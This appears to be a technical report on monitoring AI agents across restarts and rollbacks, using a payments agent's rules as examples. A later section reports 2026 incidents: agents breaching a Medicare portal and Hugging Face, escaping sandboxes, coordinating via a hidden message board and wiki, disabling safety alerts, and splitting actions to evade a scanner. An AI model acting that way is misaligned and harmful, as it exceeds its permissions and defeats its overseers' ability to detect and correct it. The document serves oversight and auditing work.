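Products differ in what their saved copies contain. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve systems and sorted them into three groups. Some, such as LangGraph, save the framework's own records: the conversation, intermediate results and the steps still to run. Others, such as the coding assistant Cline, save the project's files. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. A third group, which includes E2B, saves a whole machine with its memory and running programs. None of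 these copies can restore the state of the outside world.

After a restore, the agent may therefore work with parts from different times, in a combination that never existed before. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malware from some code, scans it and records that it is clean. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release infected code as verified, although nobody has forged anything and every part is a faithful copy.

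They trace such failures to five causes. The copy may omit part of the agent's internal state, or combine parts from different moments. The outside world may have changed since the copy was made. The model may choose differently when it repeats a step. Or the agent may have acted on the outside world without leaving a record. This last cause is probably the worst for an agent that pays bills.

### R2: a cap that resets at midnight

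For the earlier pair of transfers that together break R2, a monitor that loses its state at midnight computes different sums from one that reads the joined log:

| Time | Event | Sum after a reset at midnight | Sum over the joined log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 22:00 | transfer of 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tuesday 00:00 | restart | 0 | 3,000 |
| Tuesday 08:00 | transfer of 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,500 |

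The monitor that resets misses the breach, and its error can grow with the number of restarts. With n restarts in a 24-hour period, it can pass up to (n + 1) × 5,000 euros. A single restart at midnight raises the maximum to 10,000 euros, and three more restarts from crashes in the same period raise it to 25,000. A payment gate with the same fault would let these payments through.

Lost state can also produce false alarms under R1, because Monday's approvals are gone when the monitor checks Tuesday's transfers.

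The harness can save the monitor's state at shutdown, or the monitor can rebuild its state at startup by reading old log entries. After a crash, the monitor may need both the saved state and the log, because the saved state can be older than the last entries.

An early version of Springdrift, a program for running one agent over weeks or months, had a mild form of this problem (Brady, 2026). It gave the agent performance figures from counters that reset to zero at each restart. Brady replaced them with figures calculated from the stored history. When Springdrift starts, it loads up to 30 days of past entries by default, and older entries stay on disk. Those 30 days would be enough to rebuild a monitor's state for R1 and R2, but not the full list of paid invoices that R3 needs.

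### R3: a payment that left no record

On Tuesday at 14:00 the agent pays 900 euros to a supplier called Cedar for invoice 325. The bank sends the money, but the harness crashes before it records the payment in the log or the agent's history. The harness restarts at 14:02. The invoice is still in the mailbox, and at 14:05 the agent pays it again. The bank statement shows two payments for invoice 325, but the log shows only one, so the monitor reports no violation of R3. Joining the two sessions does not reveal the violation, because neither contains a record of the first payment.

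Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph, which resumes from a saved step and runs the later steps again, including their tool calls.

Even a system built to make agents resume correctly can have this gap. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, present a protocol that stores a hash of the agent's memory and tool descriptions in a ledger on separate, protected hardware. Before each new request from the user, the system recalculates the hash and refuses to continue if it differs from the latest one in the ledger. An update to the memory goes through these steps:

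1. The agent runs its tools.
2. The system works out what the new memory will be and saves a pending record of the change.
3. It adds the new hash to the ledger.
4. It changes the memory itself.

After a crash, the system compares the pending record with the ledger. If the ledger has the new hash, the system completes the change. Otherwise, it discards the change. In the researchers' tests, whenever a crash interrupted an update after step 3, the system completed the update on the next start.

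But the payment happens in step 1, before the pending record exists. If the harness crashes between the payment and step 3, the ledger has no new entry, and repeating the user's request can pay the supplier again. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to the usual remedy, an idempotency key, which is a reference number that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

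Writing an intent record before each payment, as in the earlier four-step procedure, also closes the gap. The record preserves the reference number so that the harness can reuse it after a crash. If the harness generated a new one instead, the bank would treat the repeated request as a new payment.

### R1: an approval that comes back

A return to a saved state can restore permission that the agent has already used. Take the stricter version of R1, in which each approval covers one transfer:

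- On Wednesday at 11:30 the bookkeeper approves 600 euros for Birch, under approval number 61.
- At 12:00 the harness saves a copy of the agent. Approval 61 is still unused.
- At 15:00 the agent pays Birch's invoice 319 under approval 61.
- At 16:00 the operator finds a damaged file and loads the noon copy.
- At 16:30 the agent pays Birch's invoice 320, also for 600 euros, under approval 61.

R3 holds because the invoices differ, and the two transfers are well within R2's cap. The 16:30 transfer breaks R1. Whether anyone notices depends on what the noon copy contained. If it included the list of used approvals, the gate will treat approval 61 as unused. If it included the monitor's state, the monitor will too. If it included the log, loading it erased the record of the 15:00 transfer, so a check of the whole log will find nothing wrong. If the log was stored elsewhere, the operator can find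 two transfers under the same approval.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend keeping active approvals, and the number of times the agent has used each, in a store that the agent cannot modify and a rollback does not change. Single-use tokens are not enough to limit how often an approval is used. In research they cite, an agent that retried or resumed after a crash could act several times on one approval because each attempt received a fresh token. To prevent this, the issuer had to keep a lasting count for the approval itself.

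Outdated instructions cause the same trouble as outdated approvals. Jin and colleagues tested an agent whose memory file had once authorised an outside company to review code. A later version of the file withdrew this permission for confidential work. The researchers restored the old version and asked the agent to send a confidential patch to the currently authorised reviewer. With the original harness, the patch went to the outside company in all ten trials. Four of five other defences also failed every time, and the fifth failed in seven trials. One of these five defences signs every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures. ElephantAgent refused to continue in all ten trials, because its reference was on other hardware and was not rolled back with the rest. It made coding tasks take 2% to 7% longer.

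The protection covers only the memory and tool descriptions. In another test, the researchers changed an ordinary working file between two requests, and the check still passed in all ten trials. The payments agent's supplier register would be protected from such changes only if it were explicitly enrolled. Deliberately restoring an earlier memory also discards any legitimate changes made since, so the user has to reapply them.

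### A proof that covers restarts

In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what information a system must keep to restore an agent safely. Their example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It saves a copy of itself, gets approval, authorises payment to one supplier and then returns to the saved copy to look at another supplier. A system that doesn't keep this information might ask for the approval again or pay both suppliers.

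Their system keeps a log of authorisations that a restore leaves unchanged, and it links every tool call to the action the call stands for. Let D be the set of actions that already have an authorisation. When the agent makes a call for action d, there are two cases:

- If d is not in D, the system checks the policy. If the policy allows the action, the system authorises it and adds it to D.
- If d is in D, the system reuses the existing authorisation and its result, so it authorises nothing new.

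In the Birch example, D contains the payment of invoice 319 when the operator loads the noon copy. If the agent asks to pay invoice 319 again, it gets the earlier result and no money moves. The payment of invoice 320 is a new action, and the policy blocks it because approval 61 has already covered a transfer.

This works only if the links in the record are right. Two transfers of 600 euros to Birch look the same unless the record shows which invoice each one pays. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if the links among those items differ.

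They also state that the guarantee survives any number of later restores, crashes and restarts. It rests on several assumptions:

- Every tool call goes through the trusted program.
- The agent cannot change the program's records or the policy.
- The storage saves each step entirely or not at all, even if the machine stops in the middle.
- The outside service recognises repeated requests or can report whether it carried one out.

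The argument therefore assumes that each step is saved whole. Many databases ensure this, but a harness that appends lines to a text file may not. The guarantee covers only authorising a payment, so after a crash like the one on Tuesday, the system still has to check with the bank whether Cedar received the money. Zheng and colleagues checked the core of their method in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and ran 19 tests of the software.

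### Choosing where to resume

The most recent saved state is not always a good place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent editing a document. Copy A passed a required check. The agent then saved an experimental edit as copy B, which failed the check, and a tool call failed soon after. A harness that always loads the newest copy would resume from B.

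The choice of state and the choice of action need separate checks. State A may still be fine as a document, but if the failed call might have changed something outside the agent, repeating the call could duplicate that change. For the payments agent, a copy from Wednesday noon could be good for restoring a damaged file on Friday, but approval 61 would have expired by then. Sometimes the right action is to stop and ask a person.

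A good final result can hide a bad decision about where to resume. An agent might resume from B and later repair the document, and the restored bytes would still match the saved ones exactly. Zhang and Liu demonstrated this with four scripted cases and 20 paired tests on real files, in which accurate restoration and successful completion concealed a starting point that the policy had excluded. They supplied the policies themselves, so the tests show whether a system follows given conditions for resuming, not whether it can work them out. They also insist that a full test include cases where the system must continue, because otherwise a system that always stops would get a perfect score.

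The record of the decision is the useful part for a log check. The operator needs to know which copy the harness loaded, what evidence supported that choice and what the agent was then allowed to do. Zhang and Liu also keep a count of attempts where a restore cannot change it, so restoring an earlier copy does not erase the failed attempts from the record.

### When the agent itself has changed

An agent can behave differently after a restart even if the rules and the log are intact. A new model or prompt is an obvious cause. Memory is a cause that is easier to overlook. The harness often writes a summary of the old session and gives it to the new session.

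Summaries of an agent's context lose users' instructions. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that shortened the context kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Extracting the constraints separately and attaching them to the summary preserved most of them. In another test, an agent did just as well when the harness replaced old tool results with placeholders as when it summarised them. Shah and Kathrotia infer that constraints disappear because a model rewrites the text, not merely because the text gets shorter.

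Suppose the bookkeeper writes on Monday, "don't pay Alder until the dispute is settled", and the midnight summary omits this. On Tuesday the agent pays Alder. The payment breaks the instruction even though the agent no longer has it, but a monitor that reads instructions only from the agent's current context would miss the violation. The instruction therefore belongs in the rules, outside the agent's memory.

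Merging notes from several sessions can turn a weak claim into a strong one. The note "an email says Birch is pre-approved" may become "Birch is pre-approved". Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labelling each note with its source's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. To trace a note to its origin, the operator must also keep the old conversation for as long as the note exists, which makes it harder to delete personal data early.

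Text that the harness has removed can still affect the agent. The server that runs a model stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, cached results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. The tests covered seven families of models with public weights, and rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cache through the interruption.

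This affects explanations, because someone who reads the logged prompt to learn why the agent paid Birch may not find the actual reason there. It does not change the verdict on a structural rule such as R1, which depends on what the agent did.

### One log from many sessions

The operator can prevent or at least detect most of these failures with the following procedure:

1. The log service, which is separate from the harness, gives each session the next number in a single series.
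2. The harness writes a start marker at the beginning of each session and a stop marker at the end.
3. Each start marker comes with a restart record. It gives the reason for the restart, the saved copy that the harness loaded, the number and hash of the last log entry, and hashes of the model, prompt and rules.
4. The harness saves the monitor's state together with the number of the last entry that the monitor has read.
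5. Before each action with an outside effect, the harness writes an intent record with a reference number.
6. After a restart, the harness looks for intents without a result and asks the outside system about each one. The agent gets its tools back only after this.
7. The monitor checks the joined log as a single trace and marks whatever depends on a gap as undecidable.

The log service has to issue the session numbers because a saved copy of a machine may include the old number. E2B can start several machines from the same copy, and they would all use the session number 12. The restart record continues the hash chain across sessions, so nobody can remove a whole day of logs without being detected.

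With a commercial model, the operator can't hash the model itself and has to record the provider's version name, which may stay the same when the provider changes something. A separate copy of the hash of the rules is also useful, because a component that ran with the wrong rules could report them as the right ones. Zhang and Liu keep an independent copy of the expected configuration for this reason. If the rules change while the agent is running, each transfer should fall entirely under the old version or entirely under the new one. Zheng and colleagues do this by switching all the rules in one step.

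A missing stop marker suggests a crash. With intent records, the log of the payment to Cedar would look like this:

| Entry | Session | Time | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97 | 8 | Tuesday 14:00 | intent to pay Cedar 900 for invoice 325, reference T97 |
| 98 | 9 | Tuesday 14:02 | restart after a crash; last entry 97; same model, prompt and rules |
| 99 | 9 | Tuesday 14:03 | bank confirms that it paid T97 at 14:00 |
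| 100 | 9 | Tuesday 14:04 | tools available to the agent |

The monitor counts one payment of invoice 325, at 14:00, and the agent has no reason to pay again. The bank could also have given a different answer:

| Bank's answer | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| It paid under this reference | Record the payment at the bank's time and do not repeat it |
| It has no such reference | Send the request again with the same reference, if the approval is still valid |
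| It cannot tell | Hold the invoice for a person and mark the transfer as undecidable |

Using the same reference matters even if the bank has no record of it, because the original request may still be on its way.

### How far a gap reaches

A complete log can contain periods without records. The agent is off between a stop marker and the next start marker, so there should be nothing to record. This assumes that the agent left no program running, so the harness should write the stop marker only after confirming that the container is down. A period without records within a session is harder to interpret. If the harness writes a short "still running" entry every few minutes, the operator can tell whether the agent was idle or logging failed.

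Suppose the log's storage fails on Wednesday from 13:00 to 15:00, and the agent keeps working. The effect on later verdicts differs by rule:

| Rule | What the log can still show | Until when the gap matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | That a transfer has a matching approval, though under the stricter version the agent may have used it during the gap | Thursday 15:00 |
| R2 | A breach that the recorded transfers prove by themselves | Thursday 15:00 |
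| R3 | A second payment of an invoice whose first payment is on record | Indefinitely |

If the recorded transfers in a 24-hour period total 5,200 euros, the agent has broken R2 no matter what happened during the gap. If they total 4,000, the verdict is undecidable, because the agent may have sent another 1,500 while the storage was down. From Thursday 15:00 onward, the preceding 24 hours no longer include any of the gap, so the monitor can decide R2 as usual. For R3, the monitor can never again rule out a violation from the log alone, because any invoice the agent pays in future could be one it already paid on Wednesday afternoon.

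The bank statement can fill many of these gaps. It lists the missing transfers, so it can be used to check R2 and, if it shows invoice numbers, R3. Checking R1 also requires the missing approvals. If the bookkeeper approves payments by clicking a button, the system that handles the clicks may have a record of the approvals.

### Tests with injected faults

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that writes a record each time it moves information between the agent's context, its history, its memory and the outside world. It also records rollbacks and tasks the agent hands to another agent. They tested it on 240 scripted runs, of which 120 were harmless and 120 contained faults. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each. Two kinds involved rollback: reusing an approval after a return to a saved state, and resuming with a leftover KV cache.

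They compared their records with two simpler logs. One used OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, and the other recorded only tool calls.

| Log | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their records, checks by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
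| Their records, with a model for some checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry log contained no lasting record of approvals, so the check flagged many harmless, approved actions. With the tool log, it missed reused approvals and leftover caches. With the full records, ordinary code caught all 40 runs with rollback faults by comparing identifiers and counting uses of approvals. Without the model, the check on these records missed ten faulty runs. In all ten, a summary had dropped an instruction without dropping any name or number that a program could look for. With the approval and cache fields removed from the records, the faulty step could be identified in 65.0% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

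The cost was small. Most records took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and their average size was 524 bytes.

These results show that the right fields make such faults easy to find. They probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the same researchers designed the records and chose the faults. Neither the records nor the tests would cover a fault they had not thought of. Shah and Kathrotia call for tests with live agents. Some operators also could not collect all the fields, because commercial providers often hide the state of the KV cache. The harness can then only note that this information is unavailable and resend the whole prompt without relying on the server's stored state.

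### Springdrift's 23 days

Few reports cover agents that ran for weeks, so Brady's account is useful despite its small scale. One instance of Springdrift worked for one operator over 23 days in March 2026 and was active on 19 of them. Its log grew to 24,035 entries. A safety system evaluated incoming messages, tool calls and finished replies. It made 4,835 decisions, including 594 requests for changes and 1,208 rejections.

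Those rejections don't mean that the agent attempted 1,208 violations. Brady attributes the high rate to ongoing development, during which thresholds changed, the agent ran on seven models from several providers, and for part of the time the system applied its full evaluation to every reply. To calculate a rejection rate for any one configuration, a reader would need to know which model and thresholds were in force at each decision. The hashes in a restart record are meant to identify them.

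Springdrift also handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes of helper agents without human intervention. Each part of the program runs as a separate process, and a supervisor restarts any process that fails while the others continue. These recoveries are good evidence that the program tolerates failures of its parts. They are weaker evidence about how it handles restarts of the whole agent, which the published operating statistics do not include, and about whether a rule such as R2 would have kept its running sum through such a restart.

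Brady uses the log alone to reconstruct a 56-second stretch of work containing six model calls and five tool calls. The example shows that a log can hold enough detail to retrace a decision later. The stored records for the whole period took up only 41.3 megabytes. Brady calls the evidence anecdotal. It comes from a single deployment whose operator also wrote the software, so it cannot show how often such a log would be incomplete elsewhere.

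In the deployment, helper agents had a tool for asking the operator a question, and its messages entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed them. The log recorded them as ordinary user messages, which hid the fault until the agent noticed odd patterns in the conversation and Brady confirmed the cause. The same fault in a payments log would matter a great deal for R1, because a "fine, go ahead" under the bookkeeper's name could have come from one of the agent's own helpers.

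## What companies found when they searched old agent logs

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies searched their own agents' stored records and found violations that nobody had reported at the time. These very large offline checks give some idea of how many violations an operator can have without knowing of any.

The searches began after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and the incident prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search as well. All three found similar behaviour, according to a 25 September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*.

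### Two clean statements from July

In late July, OpenAI said it had not identified "any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack (Quartz, 2026). On 19 June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The statement was not false, because it covered only what OpenAI had found so far and only activity as serious as the Hugging Face attack. In October the company still considered that attack its most severe case, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). But a reader could easily have taken the statement to mean there had been no other break-ins.

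OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because the model kept looking for ways around restrictions. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new monitoring, and reported no "serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since. This claim covers one model in limited internal use.

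It also depends on what counts as "serious". When OpenAI replayed earlier situations to test the new monitoring, the monitoring missed some unwanted actions, all of which the company judged minor. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. An operator with a rule against unauthorised access would count that as a violation, or at least an attempted one.

### From action to disclosure

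Anthropic disclosed its findings on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches dated back to April. OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025 and another to April 2026. In the table, a dash marks a date or reason that these reports do not give.

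| Case | Action | Discovery | Disclosure | What prompted the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to a public website so that it can cite it | October 2025 | – | 16 September 2026 | – |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | July, after the Hugging Face incident | 30 July | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI agents share a workbook through a public website, despite instructions to use only local files | April 2026 | – | 16 September | – |
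| An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 23 September to the public | OpenAI's review of old runs |
| Google finds similar behaviour by its agents | – | After the Hugging Face incident | By 25 September | The Hugging Face incident |

The Medicare case has the most complete dates. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Anthropic's earliest breaches were disclosed three to four months after they happened.

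The October case took about eleven months to become public, but OpenAI may have known about it for part of that time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report. However, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six cases as behaviour observed in the last six months. Taken literally, this means nobody noticed the October upload until at least mid-March.

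Manifold Security keeps a list of publicly reported incidents across the industry. By 30 October the list had 59 incidents, with a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The true median is probably longer, because an incident can enter the list only after somebody discloses it. For example, an incident that began on 1 September could be on the list only if it was disclosed within 59 days.

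### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server without an account, and retrieved public and non-public data.

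OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

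According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia's security team checked logs itself to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what the email described. This was sensible, since a company that missed a violation at first may still be missing part of it.

### Unrecorded, unread and unclassified

A violation is unrecorded if the log holds no trace of it. It is unread if the log holds it but no person or monitor has checked that part of the log. It is unclassified if a person or monitor has checked the relevant records without treating them as a violation. The remedy is different in each case, as a double payment by the payments agent shows:

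| | What happened | How the operator can find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecorded | The harness crashed before it logged one of the payments | Compare the log with the bank statement |
| Unread | Both payments are in the log, but nobody has checked R3 | Run the monitor on the old log |
| Unclassified | The monitor flagged the second payment, but a reviewer took it for a correction | Have someone else review the dismissed flags |

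OpenAI found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed its own records of old runs. Apparently nobody at the company had read the log of that run before, since Information Age's timeline contains no sign of an earlier examination. The logs of the cases at Anthropic and Google had probably gone unread too, because those cases came to light only when the companies went looking, but an earlier check may have missed some of them.

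Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had some evidence that nobody had read and some that nobody had classified. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* recounts that OpenAI's agents had been exploiting vulnerabilities to reach the internet through May and June. The agents also used Artifactory, an internal software repository, as a message board. In early July, the agents' traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the platform. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

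These people fixed a real problem, but they treated it as an outage. The payments company could make a similar mistake if its agent sent the bank 300 requests in an hour and an engineer simply raised the request limit.

A monitor can also miss a violation because it judges each action separately, even if it reads every record. When OpenAI tested its model for long tasks, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then got around the scanner by taking steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

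A company and an outsider sometimes disagree about whether an incident counts as a breach. On 25 September OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken information from two US government sites, one run by the Census Bureau and the other by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it had found no unauthorised access. Mother Jones reports that the company does not consider any of this a breach. The agencies might apply a different standard, for example if their terms restrict automated access.

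Every case in the table was recorded, but a log search cannot find events that are missing from the log. An incident report on OpenAI's status page describes a fault in publishing audit logs to customers, which affected records of changes to API keys, user accounts and projects. OpenAI warned that some logs for the period might be incomplete. It made such errors visible, added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event, and began recording in its databases who made each change, as a second source. No agent caused this fault, but anyone checking those logs for a changed key could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that no key had changed.

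*OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in some disclosed cases agents also weakened the monitoring itself. An absence of alerts can therefore result from misbehaviour.

### What outsiders found

Reuters reported that researchers outside OpenAI had uncovered many of the incidents, and that the company had missed several of them for months. In September a small group of investigators found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a mostly defunct German wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website.

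OpenAI replied that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlapped with cases it was already investigating. The exact number of overlapping cases would help readers estimate how much its search catches. If outsiders found ten cases and the company had already found six of them, its search would seem to catch about 60% of cases. This assumes that the outsiders' cases are as easy to find in the logs as any others, which is doubtful because outsiders mostly see activity that leaves public traces. Even so, such a rough estimate would be more informative about detection than the company's own total.

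### How the totals changed

The published totals for OpenAI count different things, and some rest on unnamed sources:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September | About two dozen | Incidents OpenAI had found | One person's estimate, given to Reuters |
| 25 September | More than 15 | OpenAI incidents made public since July | Disclosures by the company, researchers and Australia's prime minister |
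| Late September | Tens of thousands | Cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails | Unnamed sources; under investigation |
| 2 October | More than 100 | Organisations OpenAI had alerted | OpenAI |
| 16 November | More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing | OpenAI's own reports to California, according to the state's lawsuit |

The figure of tens of thousands comes from an Axios report that Mother Jones relays. According to Axios' sources, most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. Mother Jones describes the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, so testers may have deliberately provoked some of the cases. These cases can't simply be added to the confirmed incidents. They also don't show that incidents grew from two dozen to tens of thousands within two weeks,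 because one source may be counting individual runs and the other groups of related actions.

If both figures count the same kind of incident, the known total more than tripled from about two dozen in September to more than 80 in November, mainly because people kept reading old logs. The November figure appears in a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

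The total may rise further. In October OpenAI was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, more than a billion times the size of Springdrift's 23-day log. The company expected the review to take months and said it was examining the most severe cases first. If it ranks cases accurately, those it finds later should be less serious on average, but it can only rank them by what it already knows about them.

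### The companies' explanations

According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI said the incidents it disclosed in September happened because its security controls had not been good enough to catch such behaviour and its models had improved faster than it expected. In October it added that some models, "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Many security experts were more critical, saying that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

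Configuration errors also contributed. Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured tests, and OpenAI says misconfiguration also explains incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators. Responding to the lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

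These explanations concern why the agents could act as they did more than why the records went unread for so long. The amount of data is an obvious reason, but there may be others. Reuters had reported that company lawyers discouraged the Hugging Face investigators from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denied this.

A later test by OpenAI suggests that better monitoring could have flagged the Hugging Face incident in time to act. The company replayed the recorded activity from the incident through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

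The replay is still an easy test for the system, because OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like. The system's first layer also examines patterns inside the model, which customers of a commercial model usually cannot see. A case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is the response time for a violation the system caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many the system misses.

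Outside evaluators may give a better answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will receive records of flagged behaviour and interventions. If Apollo finds that models could secretly work against their developers, it will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, which evaluates advanced models, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

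### Tests, training and customers' agents

Most of these cases arose in tests, training or internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards. They were also working on difficult cybersecurity tasks, whereas the payments agent has an ordinary job and, presumably, a model with its normal safeguards. OpenAI also warned that its six reports did not show how often its models misbehave. None of these totals is a sound basis for estimating how often a customer's agent breaks a rule.

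The delays are more relevant to customers. OpenAI had its own security team and records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions weeks later, yet it apparently learned of the Medicare break-in only through a special review. A small company has far less data, so it can check all 400 of September's transfers against R1, R2 and R3 within seconds if the log has the necessary fields. Reading what the agent did between transfers takes much longer, and a company that has never done so cannot assume those records are free of violations.

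## What zero recorded violations says about the violation rate

Suppose the payments company checks all 400 of September's transfers and the monitor flags none. If the log is complete and the monitor makes no mistakes, the agent broke no rule in September. The company also wants to know how often to expect violations, because the same agent will make October's transfers. Zero violations in 400 transfers does not mean the rate is zero. An agent that breaks a rule in one transfer in 1,000 would still have no violations in about two months out of every three.

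The calculations here assume that runs are independent and that each has the same probability p of containing a violation. A run can be a transfer, a session or a test. This assumption often fails for real agents, for example after a change of model.

### The rule of three

The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

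(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 transfers the bound is 0.746%. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained to doctors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) quotes its examples, which include a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients.

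| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.746% | 0.750% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level is a property of the method. If the agent's true violation rate were above 0.746%, fewer than one month in 20 would have no recorded violations. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.746%. The log alone isn't enough to calculate that probability.

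September's log contains 400 transfers in 30 sessions, so the company could also report that at most 9.5% of sessions contain a violation. This is equivalent to the limit of 0.75% of transfers, because a session has about 13 transfers, and if each has a 0.75% chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one in a session is about 9.5%. The two figures agree only because the calculation treats transfers as independent. If violations come in bursts, it is safer to report the limit per session.

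If no transfer broke any of the company's three rules, the company can count a transfer as bad when it breaks at least one rule, and the bound on the rate of bad transfers is again 0.75%. Calculating a bound for each rule and adding them up gives a looser bound of 2.2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* finds more generally that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the result more conservative than the stated 5% level implies.

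### How much a clean record can rule out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, the same result would lower the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701.

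Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass without a single harmful output:

| True rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

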